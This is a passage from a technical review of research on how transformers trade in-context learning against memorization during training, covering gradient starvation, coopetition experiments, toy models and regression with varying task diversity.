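In these equations, c is the average probability that the feedforward network assigns to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on how well the network has memorized. The value of c starts at about 1/2 and falls toward zero as the feedforward network memorizes the labels. Because both equations contain c as a factor, memorization slows every part of in-context learning. Early in training, in-context learning barely slows memorization, because the attention layer contributes so little to the output.

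If the feedforward network can't memorize at all, c stays at 1/2. In-context learning then forms after a time of about

t_ICL ≈ N√(2π)·e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the initial value of β and w starts at zero. The theory gives times only up to a constant factor. For N = 100, the formula gives 251 when β₀ is 0, 205 when it is 0.2 and 306 when it is −0.2. Small differences in the initial weights thus lead to large differences in formation time.

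Memorization in effect slows the clock for in-context learning. The effective time that has passed by time t is

I_K(t) = 2∫₀ᵗ c(t′) dt′

and in-context learning forms when I_K reaches t_ICL. If memorization is complete enough, I_K levels off at a finite value, I_K(∞). When that value is below t_ICL, in-context learning never forms.

This explains why the distribution of outcomes near the threshold has two peaks. For example, if c decays as ½e^(−t/T), then I_K(∞) equals T. If t_ICL is 250, in-context learning forms at time 347 when T is 500 and at 847 when T is 260, but never when T is 240. Long delays occur only when T is slightly above 250, so few runs have them. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold and found that, as expected, in-context learning either formed fairly early or did not form within about 450,000 iterations.

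The theory can also distinguish a speed limit from a capacity limit. If the feedforward network can never fully memorize the data, I_K grows without bound and in-context learning always forms eventually. If I_K levels off, whether in-context learning forms depends on the relative speeds of memorization and in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy trained feedforward networks separately on 500 to 50,000 vectors and found that I_K leveled off across this range, at a value proportional to about K^0.7. Capacity was therefore not the constraint in their setup, although they do not rule it out in others.

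Since t_ICL is proportional to N, the number of vectors at the threshold should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent in the one-layer transformer was 1.41. This match strongly supports the theory, because the 0.7 came from feedforward networks that had no context to learn from. With this exponent, doubling the sequence length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

A weak statistical effect starts the process here too. When a sequence contains more +1 than −1 labels, the missing label is more likely to be +1, so even an attention layer that just averages the labels helps slightly, and this pushes w upward. Nguyen and Reddy removed the effect by giving every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind. Many more networks then failed to learn in context, and the threshold rose sharply.

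### Gradient starvation and the neural race

Researchers studied this kind of interference before they looked for it in transformer circuits. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation*. The paper describes a simplified network that learns to recognize a class from two features, one present in every example of the class and the other in only some. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

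Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane, arranged as interlocking curves. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fit between the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not help, and neither did weight decay or a different optimizer.

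Their theorem concerns two features whose learning is coupled, with the first feature stronger than the second. If s₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂* is the network's response to the second at the end of training, then

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

so strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. The proof covers classification into two classes with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of the weights. The features of such networks stay almost fixed during training. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a circuit such as an induction head, which has to build new features and forms abruptly, and it says nothing about which solution forms first. Pezeshki and colleagues also propose a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which penalizes large logits instead of large weights. In their theory this removes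 the coupling between features, and in the example with the two curves it restored the curved boundary.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyze competition between pathways, the routes that information can take through a network. Their networks are linear except for gates that switch parts of the network on or off for each input. In simplified form, the strength of a connection grows at a rate given by

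the sum, over all pathways through the connection, of (strength of the rest of the pathway) × (target − current output)

When one pathway already produces the target, the last term is close to zero for every other pathway active on the same inputs, so their learning stalls. Pathways therefore race to fit the data. A pathway learns faster if its inputs correlate more strongly with the outputs, and a connection learns faster if more pathways run through it.

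In one example, a network has seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, and it trains on only four output groups for each input group, or 28 of the 49 combinations. All 28 pass through the same hidden layer, while each input group has its own first-layer weights, which only four combinations use. The shared layer learns faster, and its weights change about √7, or 2.6, times as much. The network comes to represent an item the same way whichever input group it arrives on, and it answers correctly on the 21 combinations missing from training, so the faster solution here is also the more general one.

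The equations of Saxe and colleagues are exact for squared-error loss if the pathways' data have compatible statistics and the initial weights line up with them. Simulations from small random weights came close to the predictions. But Saxe and colleagues set the gates in advance for each input. In Gibson and colleagues' argument, the network learns the gate, and the gate's movement deprives the slower circuit of training signal.

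### A model in which neither solution starves the other

All these accounts have one solution slowing another by reducing its gradient. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* studies a model that leaves this out. Its prediction for an input x is again a weighted average:

prediction = θ(x) × in-weights prediction + (1 − θ(x)) × in-context prediction

The gate θ(x) can take a different value for each input. Each predictor learns only from its own loss, and the gate moves toward whichever predictor has the lower total loss so far on that input.

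The in-weights predictor keeps a separate table of label probabilities for each query. With C possible labels and n examples of a query, the best such predictor has an excess loss of about

(C − 1)/2 × ln n / n

With ten labels, this error is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the sequence, giving more weight to those whose items resemble the query. Its attention can become only so sharp, so any irrelevant labels in the sequence leave an error that more training can't remove. These two errors explain the model's shift from in-context to in-weights learning if the labels are nearly deterministic.

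A theorem about *regret* shows that gradient-based training can choose between the two predictors without advance information about which will do better. Regret is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor. The whole model's regret relative to the best in-weights predictor is at most the regret of learning the gate plus the regret of learning the table. With standard gradient methods, both terms grow more slowly than the number of examples, so the average regret per example shrinks to zero. An early lead for in-context learning therefore can't permanently prevent a better in-weights solution from forming. For the same reason, the model can't explain the networks with 94 chains, where the initial weights determined which solution formed.

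The model is more useful for explaining why a network can use different solutions on different inputs. In one test, 20 Omniglot characters made up 90% of the queries and the other 1,603 made up the rest. A two-layer transformer at first learned in context on the rare characters, but it never did so on the common ones. By step 200, each common character had appeared about 200 times, while a rare one took about 100,000 steps to appear that often. The network could therefore memorize the common characters before it had learned to use the context.

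One result goes against the model. With heavy noise added to the images, a transformer trained only on sequences that required stored labels never became more accurate than one trained only on sequences with a useful context. Under the model, the gate should then have kept favoring the context, but transformers trained on the usual mixture still lost in-context learning as training data increased.

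## How competing solutions share parts

Most of the models described so far give each solution its own weights, so one solution can only slow the other down. In a real transformer, two solutions can use the same heads, and learning one may then help build the other. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied such a case to find out why in-context learning appears at all in networks that later lose it. They borrowed the word *coopetition* from game theory, where it describes competitors who also cooperate.

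### A small network and four tests

They reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a network small enough to analyze in detail. It has two attention layers with eight heads each, a width of 64 and no feedforward layers. A separate, pretrained image-recognition network turns each handwritten character into a vector. Each training sequence contains two character-label pairs and then a query. One of the pairs shows the query's character, usually in a different drawing. The dataset has 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and every character keeps the same label throughout training.

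The researchers use four tests, which they call evaluators, to distinguish the possible strategies. In the examples below, the characters X, Y and Z are labeled 23, 24 and 25 during training.

| Test | Example | Scored as correct | Strategy that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X 0 Y 1 X ? | 0 | In-context learning |
| IWL | Y 24 Z 25 X ? | 23 | In-weights learning |
| CIWL | Y 23 Z 25 X ? | 23 | In-weights learning, with or without help from the context |
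| Flip | X 24 Y 23 X ? | 24 | In-context learning |

The CIWL test includes the correct label but places it next to the wrong character. A network that only matches characters finds no X in the context and has to guess. A network that has stored the association between X and 23 can pick 23 from the two labels in the context. The Flip test, the label swap described earlier, shows which strategy is dominant. A score of 1 means the network always follows the context, and a score of 0 means it always follows the stored association.

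For the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, the researchers counted only the two labels in the context as possible answers, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The IWL test has no correct label in the context, so they counted all 12,800 labels as possible answers.

In-context learning formed early and dominated the Flip test. It then coexisted with CIWL between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, while the Flip score fell from near 1 toward 0. By the end, the network had lost in-context learning and scored 98.7% on the CIWL test. But it had hardly any pure in-weights learning. Even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL test was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing.

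The final strategy is therefore CIWL, the hybrid mentioned earlier. The network can use its stored labels only if the correct label appears in the sequence, as it always does in training.

### Two circuits with the same second layer

The final network uses its second-layer heads to copy labels. On the sequence Y 23 Z 25 X ?, these heads attend from the final X to 23, even though 23 comes right after Y. To check that this attention determines the answer, Singh and colleagues left one second-layer head active at a time and set by hand how it divided its attention between the two labels. The network's answers followed the division almost perfectly.

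An induction head also attends from the query to a label and copies it. The two strategies differ in what the first layer has written at the label's position. The steps on the training sequence X 23 Y 24 X ? are as follows.

| Step | In-context learning | CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at the position of 23 | Attends to the previous position and writes a mark of the character X | Attends to 23 itself and writes a vector that resembles the characters usually labeled 23 |
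| Layer 2, at the final X | Attends to the label whose vector best matches X | The same |
| Output | Copies that label, 23 | The same |

In both in-context learning and CIWL, the second layer attends to a label position that carries a vector resembling X. In-context learning gets this vector from the neighboring image, while CIWL gets it from the weights. When the labels are swapped, as in X 24 Y 23 X ?, in-context learning puts the vector at 24, because X comes just before it. CIWL still puts it at 23, so the same second layer gives the opposite answer.

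The attention patterns show that as in-context learning fades, the first-layer heads at the label positions shift their attention from the previous position to their own. The researchers interpret these heads as turning each label into a typical image of its character, but they could not verify this directly.

Ablations of the final network fit this interpretation. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7% to 98.5%, so the first layer matters through what it passes to the second. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's keys lowered accuracy to 57.5%. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy to 59.3%, but removing it from the queries lowered accuracy only to 95.4%. The first layer's output therefore matters at the labels and contributes little at the final character.

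CIWL does not need two attention layers. When Singh and colleagues trained a network with a single attention layer on the same data, it learned CIWL just as well, though it never developed in-context learning. The final two-layer network still depends heavily on its first layer, probably because CIWL shares the second layer with the induction circuit, which does require a first layer.

### Combining layers from different checkpoints

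Similar attention patterns don't prove that the two strategies use the same weights. To test whether they do, Singh and colleagues combined parts of the network from different *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. This method is often called grafting.

They took the second layer and the unembedding from the end of training, when in-context learning was gone, and put them into every earlier checkpoint. Except for a short period at the start, the combined networks behaved like the originals, with in-context learning rising, peaking and fading at the usual times. So at the peak, second-layer weights from a network that could no longer learn in context still worked well as part of an in-context circuit.

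They also did the reverse, fixing the input layer and the first attention layer at one checkpoint and combining them with second layers from later in training. The combined networks behaved like the checkpoint that supplied the first layer. For example, when the first layer came from the period when in-context learning dominated, the network still followed the context, no matter how late in training the second layer came from.

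The switch from in-context learning to CIWL therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer. By the end of training, the first half of the in-context circuit has been dismantled, not just masked, while the second half remains. Restoring the first layer from earlier in training can recover in-context learning, but ablating parts of the final network could not.

### How the slow solution helps the fast one

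If CIWL and in-context learning share a second layer, training on one could help the other form. Singh and colleagues tested this with "ICL-only" sequences. These pair characters with labels at random in each sequence, so the model can't solve them by memorizing pairings and has to use in-context learning.

When in-context learning was the only option, the network stayed for a long time on a plateau with a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69, where it had learned only to guess between the two labels in the context. The same architecture developed in-context learning quickly on ordinary training data, where CIWL is also possible.

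The researchers then repeated the ICL-only training with the second layer and unembedding copied from the end of an ordinary run and frozen. In-context learning now formed quickly. Only the first layer had to be trained, so the network no longer had to learn two interdependent parts at once.

But the borrowed weights came from a network that had used in-context learning for a period, which may have left them in a useful state. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data like the CIWL test, where the query's character never appears in the context, so in-context learning is useless. They borrowed second layers from different points in this "CIWL-only" run.

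Second layers saved between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences allowed in-context learning to form on ICL-only data, but earlier and later ones did not. Presumably the early ones did not yet match and copy well enough, and the late ones had become too specialized. So a second layer that develops purely for CIWL passes through a stage when it can support in-context learning.

Late weights from the ordinary run worked, but late weights from the CIWL-only run failed. This suggests that the early period of in-context learning keeps the second layer usable for both strategies. That period doesn't fully explain the sharing, however, because the CIWL-only run produced usable weights earlier in training without it.

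The help seems to go mainly from CIWL to in-context learning. Ku and colleagues suggest that early in-context learning may speed up in-weights learning, much as an animal's ability to learn may speed up evolution. Results from the two-layer network don't support this. When Singh and colleagues kept the first-layer heads from attending to the previous position throughout training, in-context learning never appeared, but CIWL formed at nearly the usual pace.

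They also checked whether in-context learning appears only because the random initial weights happen to contain most of the circuit. In their main run, three of the eight first-layer heads attended to the previous position. They removed these three heads and trained again from the same initial weights. In-context learning still formed, slightly later, so other heads can take on the same role.

In-context learning depends on this help more in some setups than in others. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* includes a similar experiment with larger networks, trained on sequences like those in the 2023 in-context test. An ordinary 12-layer network, a 4-layer network and two other designs all reached nearly 100% accuracy within a million steps. In-context learning can therefore form without a second strategy to help it. The two-layer experiments support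 the narrower claim that a partly trained second layer shortens a plateau that would otherwise last very long.

### When CIWL forms too early

CIWL helps in-context learning emerge only while CIWL itself is incomplete. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on ordinary data, which both strategies can solve. In-context learning appeared for a while in runs continued from early checkpoints before CIWL replaced it again, but it never appeared in runs continued from late checkpoints.

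There are two plausible reasons. A network with complete CIWL already answers the training sequences correctly, so little gradient remains to build another solution, as in the gate model of the previous section. Its second layer may also have become too specialized for an induction circuit to use, as the borrowing experiments indicate. The two effects occur together in late checkpoints, and this experiment does not separate them.

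The same reasoning may explain why in-context learning fails to appear on some datasets. The two-layer network never developed it when trained on only 1,600 characters with five drawings of each. Singh and colleagues suspect that CIWL forms too quickly when there is less to memorize. With 20 drawings of each character, in-context learning appeared briefly but did not dominate the Flip test.

Some of the results are specific to this network. In the two-layer version, in-context learning appeared when the network learned a separate vector for each position, but not with two other common ways of representing position. Adding feedforward layers gave similar results on the main dataset. But with five drawings per character instead of 20, in-context learning faded and then came back, so it is hard to say which strategy these networks end up using.

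### A toy model of coopetition

Singh and colleagues summarized these findings in a mathematical model with four vectors, a, b, c and d. Mechanism 1 represents in-context learning and uses a, b and c. Mechanism 2 represents CIWL and uses d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer, while a and d represent the two competing uses of the first layer.

Each vector has a correct value, marked with an asterisk. The errors of the two mechanisms are

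E₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the others. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of the resulting numbers. If any of the three vectors in a mechanism is zero, the product is zero, so a mechanism works only when all three parts are nonzero.

Gradient descent then adjusts all four vectors to reduce the loss

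L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a⊗d‖²

Because the model multiplies the errors, learning either mechanism makes the first term small. The constant μ ≥ 0 sets how much worse mechanism 1 is in the long run. If μ is positive, a perfect mechanism 1 still leaves a loss of μE₂, while a perfect mechanism 2 brings the first term to zero. The last term, α‖a‖²‖d‖², represents competition for the first layer. It adds a penalty when a and d are both nonzero, and α sets the size of that penalty.

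In the simulations, a, b and c each contain 20 numbers and d contains 160. Both μ and α are 0.1. The larger size makes d slower to learn because the simulations divide each sum of squares by its number of terms. Each number in d therefore gets about an eighth of the gradient that a number in a would get under the same conditions.

### Why the slow mechanism takes over

The direction in which gradient descent pushes d follows from the loss:

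−∂L/∂d = (E₁ + μ)(−∂E₂/∂d) − 2α‖a‖²d

The first part improves mechanism 2, and its strength depends on mechanism 1's error, E₁. Once mechanism 1 is perfect, E₁ is zero and the factor in front is just μ. If μ is 0.1, mechanism 2 still gets a weak push to improve. If μ is zero, it gets none, and the second part shrinks d toward zero.

A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose b and c are already correct and the vectors are scaled so that E₁ and E₂ are 1 when a and d are zero. Suppose also that the competition term equals α when both mechanisms are complete. With α = 0.1, the loss is as follows.

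| Mechanisms learned | Loss if μ = 0.1 | Loss if μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Only the fast one | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the slow one | 0 | 0 |

With μ at 0.1, learning the fast mechanism removes most of the loss. It also reduces the factor E₁ + μ from 1.1 to 0.1, so mechanism 2 learns from a signal one eleventh as strong. But d keeps growing, and as it does, the competition term starts to shrink a. This makes mechanism 1 less accurate, which strengthens the push on d and weakens the competition against it. The push that maintains a is proportional to E₂, so it disappears as mechanism 2 approaches the correct answer, and a eventually goes to zero.

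When μ is zero, the fast mechanism alone brings the loss to zero, leaving nothing for the slow one to improve. Both mechanisms would be equally good on their own, so the one that forms first stays.

A positive long-run advantage μ does not guarantee a takeover in every version of these equations. In the simplified case, where b and c stay fixed, raising the competition strength α from 0.1 to 0.2 prevents one. Training then settles with the fast mechanism at about 93% of full strength and the slow one at about 38%.

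In the full simulations with μ at 0.1, mechanism 1 usually rose and fell as expected, although with some random starting values the vectors never left the initial plateau. Just as mechanism 1 neared completion, mechanism 2 briefly got worse before improving again, which Singh and colleagues had not planned. They went back to the transformer and found that its loss on the CIWL test had a similar brief rise. They suspect that competition from the newly formed in-context circuit causes this rise, but they did not establish it.

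The model shows that a few conditions are enough to produce transience, but it does not derive those conditions from a transformer. The researchers chose which parts the mechanisms share, made d slow by giving it more numbers, and used μ to set the long-run advantage of mechanism 2. The competition term is also an assumption. A real first layer has eight heads, and the model does not explain why some could not attend to the previous position while others attend to their own position. Multiplying the errors is a further simplification, because a transformer's components add their contributions to the logits.

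### Making in-context learning last

The model leads to a testable prediction that if in-context learning forms faster than CIWL and is no worse in the long run, it should remain dominant even though the data still allow CIWL. This case corresponds to setting μ to zero in the model.

To do something similar in the transformer, Singh and colleagues tried to remove a disadvantage of in-context learning. In-context learning has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, and that drawing varies between sequences, whereas CIWL matches the query to a label that is always the same. They changed the training data so that the matching image in the context was identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the dataset, so CIWL was as difficult as before.

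In-context learning now persisted in the two-layer network. The network's score on the Flip test rose to 1 and stayed there, whereas in the ordinary run of about 20 million sequences it fell to 0.

The researchers repeated the test in a 12-layer transformer with feedforward layers, using the longer sequences from their 2023 experiments. Three of the eight images in the context were now copies of the query. In-context learning again stayed dominant, with no sign of decline after about 400 million sequences. This is weaker evidence than the small network's result, because in-context learning takes much longer to fade in the larger network. Even with ordinary data, the larger network had only partly lost in-context learning by that point, and the longest runs in 2023 covered four times as many sequences.

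Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) also found that identical images help in-context learning, but they explain the effect differently. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, they trained a transformer on mixed data in which 90% of the sequences contained the query's character and 10% required stored labels. Copies of the query in the context made in-context learning stronger and less transient, and a single copy was enough. With photographs and textures, in-context learning did not form without copies.

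Bratulić and colleagues attribute this to how the two halves of the induction circuit depend on each other. When the images are identical, matching is trivial, so attention to the previous position can develop. They found a clear previous-token head only in the network trained with copies.

In the toy model's terms, copies may therefore speed up mechanism 1 as well as reduce μ, and both changes favor in-context learning. The experiment confirms the prediction that in-context learning can be made to last, but it does not show that removing the long-run disadvantage was the only cause. A cleaner test would change how well in-context learning can eventually do without changing how long it takes to form.

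## Why the early solution is replaced

In the toy model of coopetition, the slow mechanism takes over because the researchers gave it a long-run advantage, μ. On some regression tasks, this advantage can be calculated instead of assumed. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed a task for which the best general solution and the best memorizing solution both have exact formulas.

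### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Each task is a list of eight numbers, w. Each example consists of an input x, also eight numbers, and a target

y = w·x + noise

where w·x multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. Before training, the researchers draw M task vectors from a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution centered on zero and keep them fixed, so M is the task diversity. Each training sequence uses one of these vectors to produce 16 examples with new inputs and new noise. The network has to predict each target from the examples before it.

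Both solutions estimate w from the examples and then multiply the estimate by the new input. They differ in what they assume about w. The generalizing solution is *ridge regression*, which assumes that w could be any vector from the bell-curve distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, one per row, y holds the targets, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Without σ²I, the estimate would be ordinary least squares. That term shrinks the estimate toward zero, most strongly when there are few examples.

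The memorizing solution assumes that w is one of the M training vectors and takes a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pₘwₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp(−Eₘ / 2σ²)

Eₘ is the total squared error of vector wₘ on the examples so far, and the weights pₘ sum to one. This solution also uses the context, but only to infer which stored vector applies.

A case with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the two training tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. Suppose also that every example has the input 1 and that the noise in these examples happens to be zero.

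| True slope | Examples seen | Generalizing estimate | Memorizing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training task) | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 (training task) | 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2 (new task) | 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 (new task) | 4 | 1.88 | 1.00 |

The memorizing solution is better on the training task because it can identify that task from a single example. On the new task, it uses the nearest slope it has memorized, and more examples don't help.

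When the number of training tasks M is large, most new tasks have close neighbors among them, so the memorizing solution and ridge regression give similar answers. But for any finite M, memorizing gives the lowest possible training loss, so a network that performs ridge regression could still reduce its training loss by memorizing.

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on this task. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks closely matched the memorizing solution. To see which solution networks with more tasks would approach, the researchers increased the number of training sequences while keeping the number of tasks, M, fixed. More data moved the predictions toward memorization below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and toward ridge regression above it. In a four-layer network trained on up to 1,024 tasks, the predictions first approached ridge regression and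 then moved away. The training step at which they were closest to ridge regression grew as about M^0.47, so it nearly doubled when M quadrupled.

A preference for simple solutions explains only why the network first approaches ridge regression, while a preference for low loss explains only why it eventually memorizes.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) combines the two preferences and lets the balance between them change during training. The form of this trade-off comes from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same output.

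The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it on n data points. The updated distribution favors the neighborhood of whichever solution has the lower value of

cost ≈ nℓ + λ ln n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity.

The coefficient λ depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. As ε gets smaller, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is a², b can take any value, the area is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. In these simple cases, each weight that needs a precise value adds 1/2 to λ. A solution with a low λ constrains the network's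 weights much less.

In a hypothetical example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.110 and a λ of 50, while a more accurate one might have a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 100.

| Data points n | Cost of the simple solution | Cost of the accurate solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,561 | 1,921 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,576 | 11,151 | Accurate |

The preference changes from the simple solution to the accurate one at about 54,500 data points. If the simple solution's loss were 0.105, which would halve the gap between the two losses, the change would come at about 116,700. With enough data, the accurate solution is always preferred, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n.

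Carroll and colleagues apply this to transformers by treating longer training like more data. As the number of tasks grows, the memorizing solution should become more complex, because it has more vectors to store, and its advantage in loss over ridge regression should shrink. With few tasks, memorization should be simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so networks should learn it directly. With an intermediate number, they should approach ridge regression first and memorize later. With many tasks, they should stay with ridge regression for a very long time.

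They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps on 1 to 32,768 tasks. Error on new tasks showed the expected pattern.

| Training tasks | Error on new tasks during training | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No approach to ridge regression | Memorizing |
| 6 to 8 | Partial dip, then a rise | Memorizing |
| 16 to 128 | Falls toward the level of ridge regression, then rises | Memorizing |
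| 182 to 256 | Falls, then rises partway | In between |
| 362 or more | Falls and stays low | Ridge regression |

The researchers also compared how the networks' predictions changed over training. They gave every saved checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all from a task that every training set included, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the predictions varied most. The second direction matched the difference between the two solutions, although the analysis had no information about either. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight toward memorization, while those trained on more tasks first bent further toward ridge regression. This analysis can produce curved paths from random drift alone, so the bend is meaningful mainly because it coincided with the turn in the error on new tasks.

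Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by moving the weights around their trained values with small, noisy gradient steps and measuring the average rise in loss. A large rise means the solution needs precise weights. In networks that had memorized their tasks, λ increased with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience begins. The difference in loss between the two solutions shrank at the same time. Both trends match the prediction.

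The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. The value of λ for ridge regression comes from a network that saw unlimited tasks, not from the networks that approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. With more than 32 tasks, the estimates of λ for memorizing networks stopped rising, perhaps because these networks had memorized their tasks only approximately. When the researchers tracked λ through training, it spiked near the turning point in some networks, as it should when a complex solution replaces a simple one. In others trained on more tasks, the spike was faint or missing, though a general decline in λ around the same time may have hidden it.

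The theory also predicts that memorization should always replace ridge regression eventually, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never made the switch. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have lacked capacity, trained for too short a time or become less able to change as training went on. Gradient descent may also not follow the rules of Bayesian inference. They did not settle on an explanation.

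### Predicting when the switch happens

The local learning coefficient can't be calculated for an ideal predictor, only estimated for a trained network, so Carroll and colleagues could test just the general trends. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* proposes a similar trade-off that gives numerical predictions. It describes a network's output as a mixture of the two solutions:

output = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

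The share p is σ(η), where σ is the same S-shaped function that converts logits into probabilities, and η is the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorization:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is on the training tasks. K is a solution's complexity, measured as the compressed size of its code and any data it needs. The memorizing solution has to include all the task vectors, so K_mem grows with the number of tasks.

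The researchers fit the remaining three numbers, α, β and γ, to the networks' outputs. A larger α means later training adds less evidence for the more accurate solution, β sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ sets the weight of the loss term. Early in training the loss term is small, so η is negative and the simpler, generalizing solution dominates. As N grows, η becomes positive and the memorizing solution dominates.

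They tested the formula on regression, a labeling task, and a simpler task where the network sees balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and predicts the type of the next ball. For each task, they fit the three numbers using some checkpoints and then predicted the outputs of others. For regression, the predictions accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs. On all three tasks, p correlated at 0.98 or higher with a direct measurement of how close each network was to the two solutions.

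This is an impressive fit for three adjustable numbers, and leaving out either the slowing of evidence or the preference for simplicity made it worse. But it covers only sequences from the training tasks. The two solutions differ most on new tasks, which were left for later work.

Setting η to zero gives the amount of training at which the two solutions have equal shares:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

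Adding tasks increases the difference in complexity and reduces ΔL, and both changes delay memorization. The exponent magnifies the delay. For example, if α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL makes N* 16 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that the time to memorization grows faster than the number of tasks.

In the urn task, the measured times grew this way, though the last two transitions came later than predicted. The researchers attribute the delay to their schedule for lowering the learning rate.

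If N* grows this fast, a network may seem to have settled on the generalizing solution even though it would switch with more training. This could explain why some of the networks Carroll and colleagues trained did not leave ridge regression during training. In the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks moved slowly toward memorization, which conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the generalizing solution. The two solutions also become nearly identical as the number of tasks grows, so ΔL approaches zero and the predicted switch may come too late to observe.

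The regression results seem to show slower growth. Besides the exponent of 0.47 in the four-layer network, Carroll and colleagues found that error on new tasks was lowest after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128, which is 5.7 times as long for eight times as many tasks. These step counts don't support faster-than-proportional growth in regression, but they don't contradict the formula either, because they mark the point where a network starts to move away from ridge regression, while N* marks the point where it is halfway to memorization.

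The formula also gives the same answer for every network with the same architecture, data and amount of training, so it can't explain the split outcomes at 94 Markov chains. Those outcomes depend on how fast the solutions form as well as on their loss and complexity.

### One function learned in stages

Both accounts treat ridge regression and memorization as separate solutions that compete for the network's output. Turnbull and Simon argue instead that on this task, ridge regression is an unfinished version of memorization. Their evidence comes mainly from kernel regression, in which a model called a kernel machine adds up fixed functions of the input and learns only how much of each to include. A kernel machine forms no circuits, yet it also generalizes before it memorizes.

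The earlier example with slopes 1 and −1 shows how a model can pass through ridge regression on the way to memorization. Let s be the sum of xy over the examples and S the sum of x². The memorizing estimate then simplifies to

ŵ_mem = tanh(s/σ²)

This is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 1 and −1, which is why the estimate snaps to the nearest training slope. A learner that can only fit a straight line to the training data will find the line that best approximates this curve. If S is the same in every sequence, that line is

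ŵ = s/(S + σ²)

which is exactly ridge regression. The learner has seen only two slopes, but its estimate works for any slope because it has not yet learned the part of the curve that flattens out. To learn that part, it needs higher powers of s.

Kernel machines of the kind Turnbull and Simon study learn low-degree polynomials before high-degree ones. With several input dimensions, this gives three phases:

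1. The model ignores the examples and applies the average of the training tasks to the new input.
2. It learns a term of degree three, which adds up yᵢxᵢ over the examples and multiplies the result by the new input. If the inputs spread evenly in all directions, this sum is roughly proportional to w, so the model can handle tasks it has never seen.
3. It learns terms of higher degree, which pull its estimates toward the training tasks.

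The higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the training task distribution, which can be described by its *cumulants*. The first two cumulants are the mean and the covariance, the third measures skewness, and the fourth, which this account calls kurtosis, measures how much the tails differ from those of a bell curve. For a bell-curve distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero. Ridge regression assumes such a distribution, so it uses only the first two. A finite set of training tasks has nonzero higher cumulants by chance, which the memorizing solution uses. These shrink as the number of tasks grows, which offers another explanation for the effect of task diversity.

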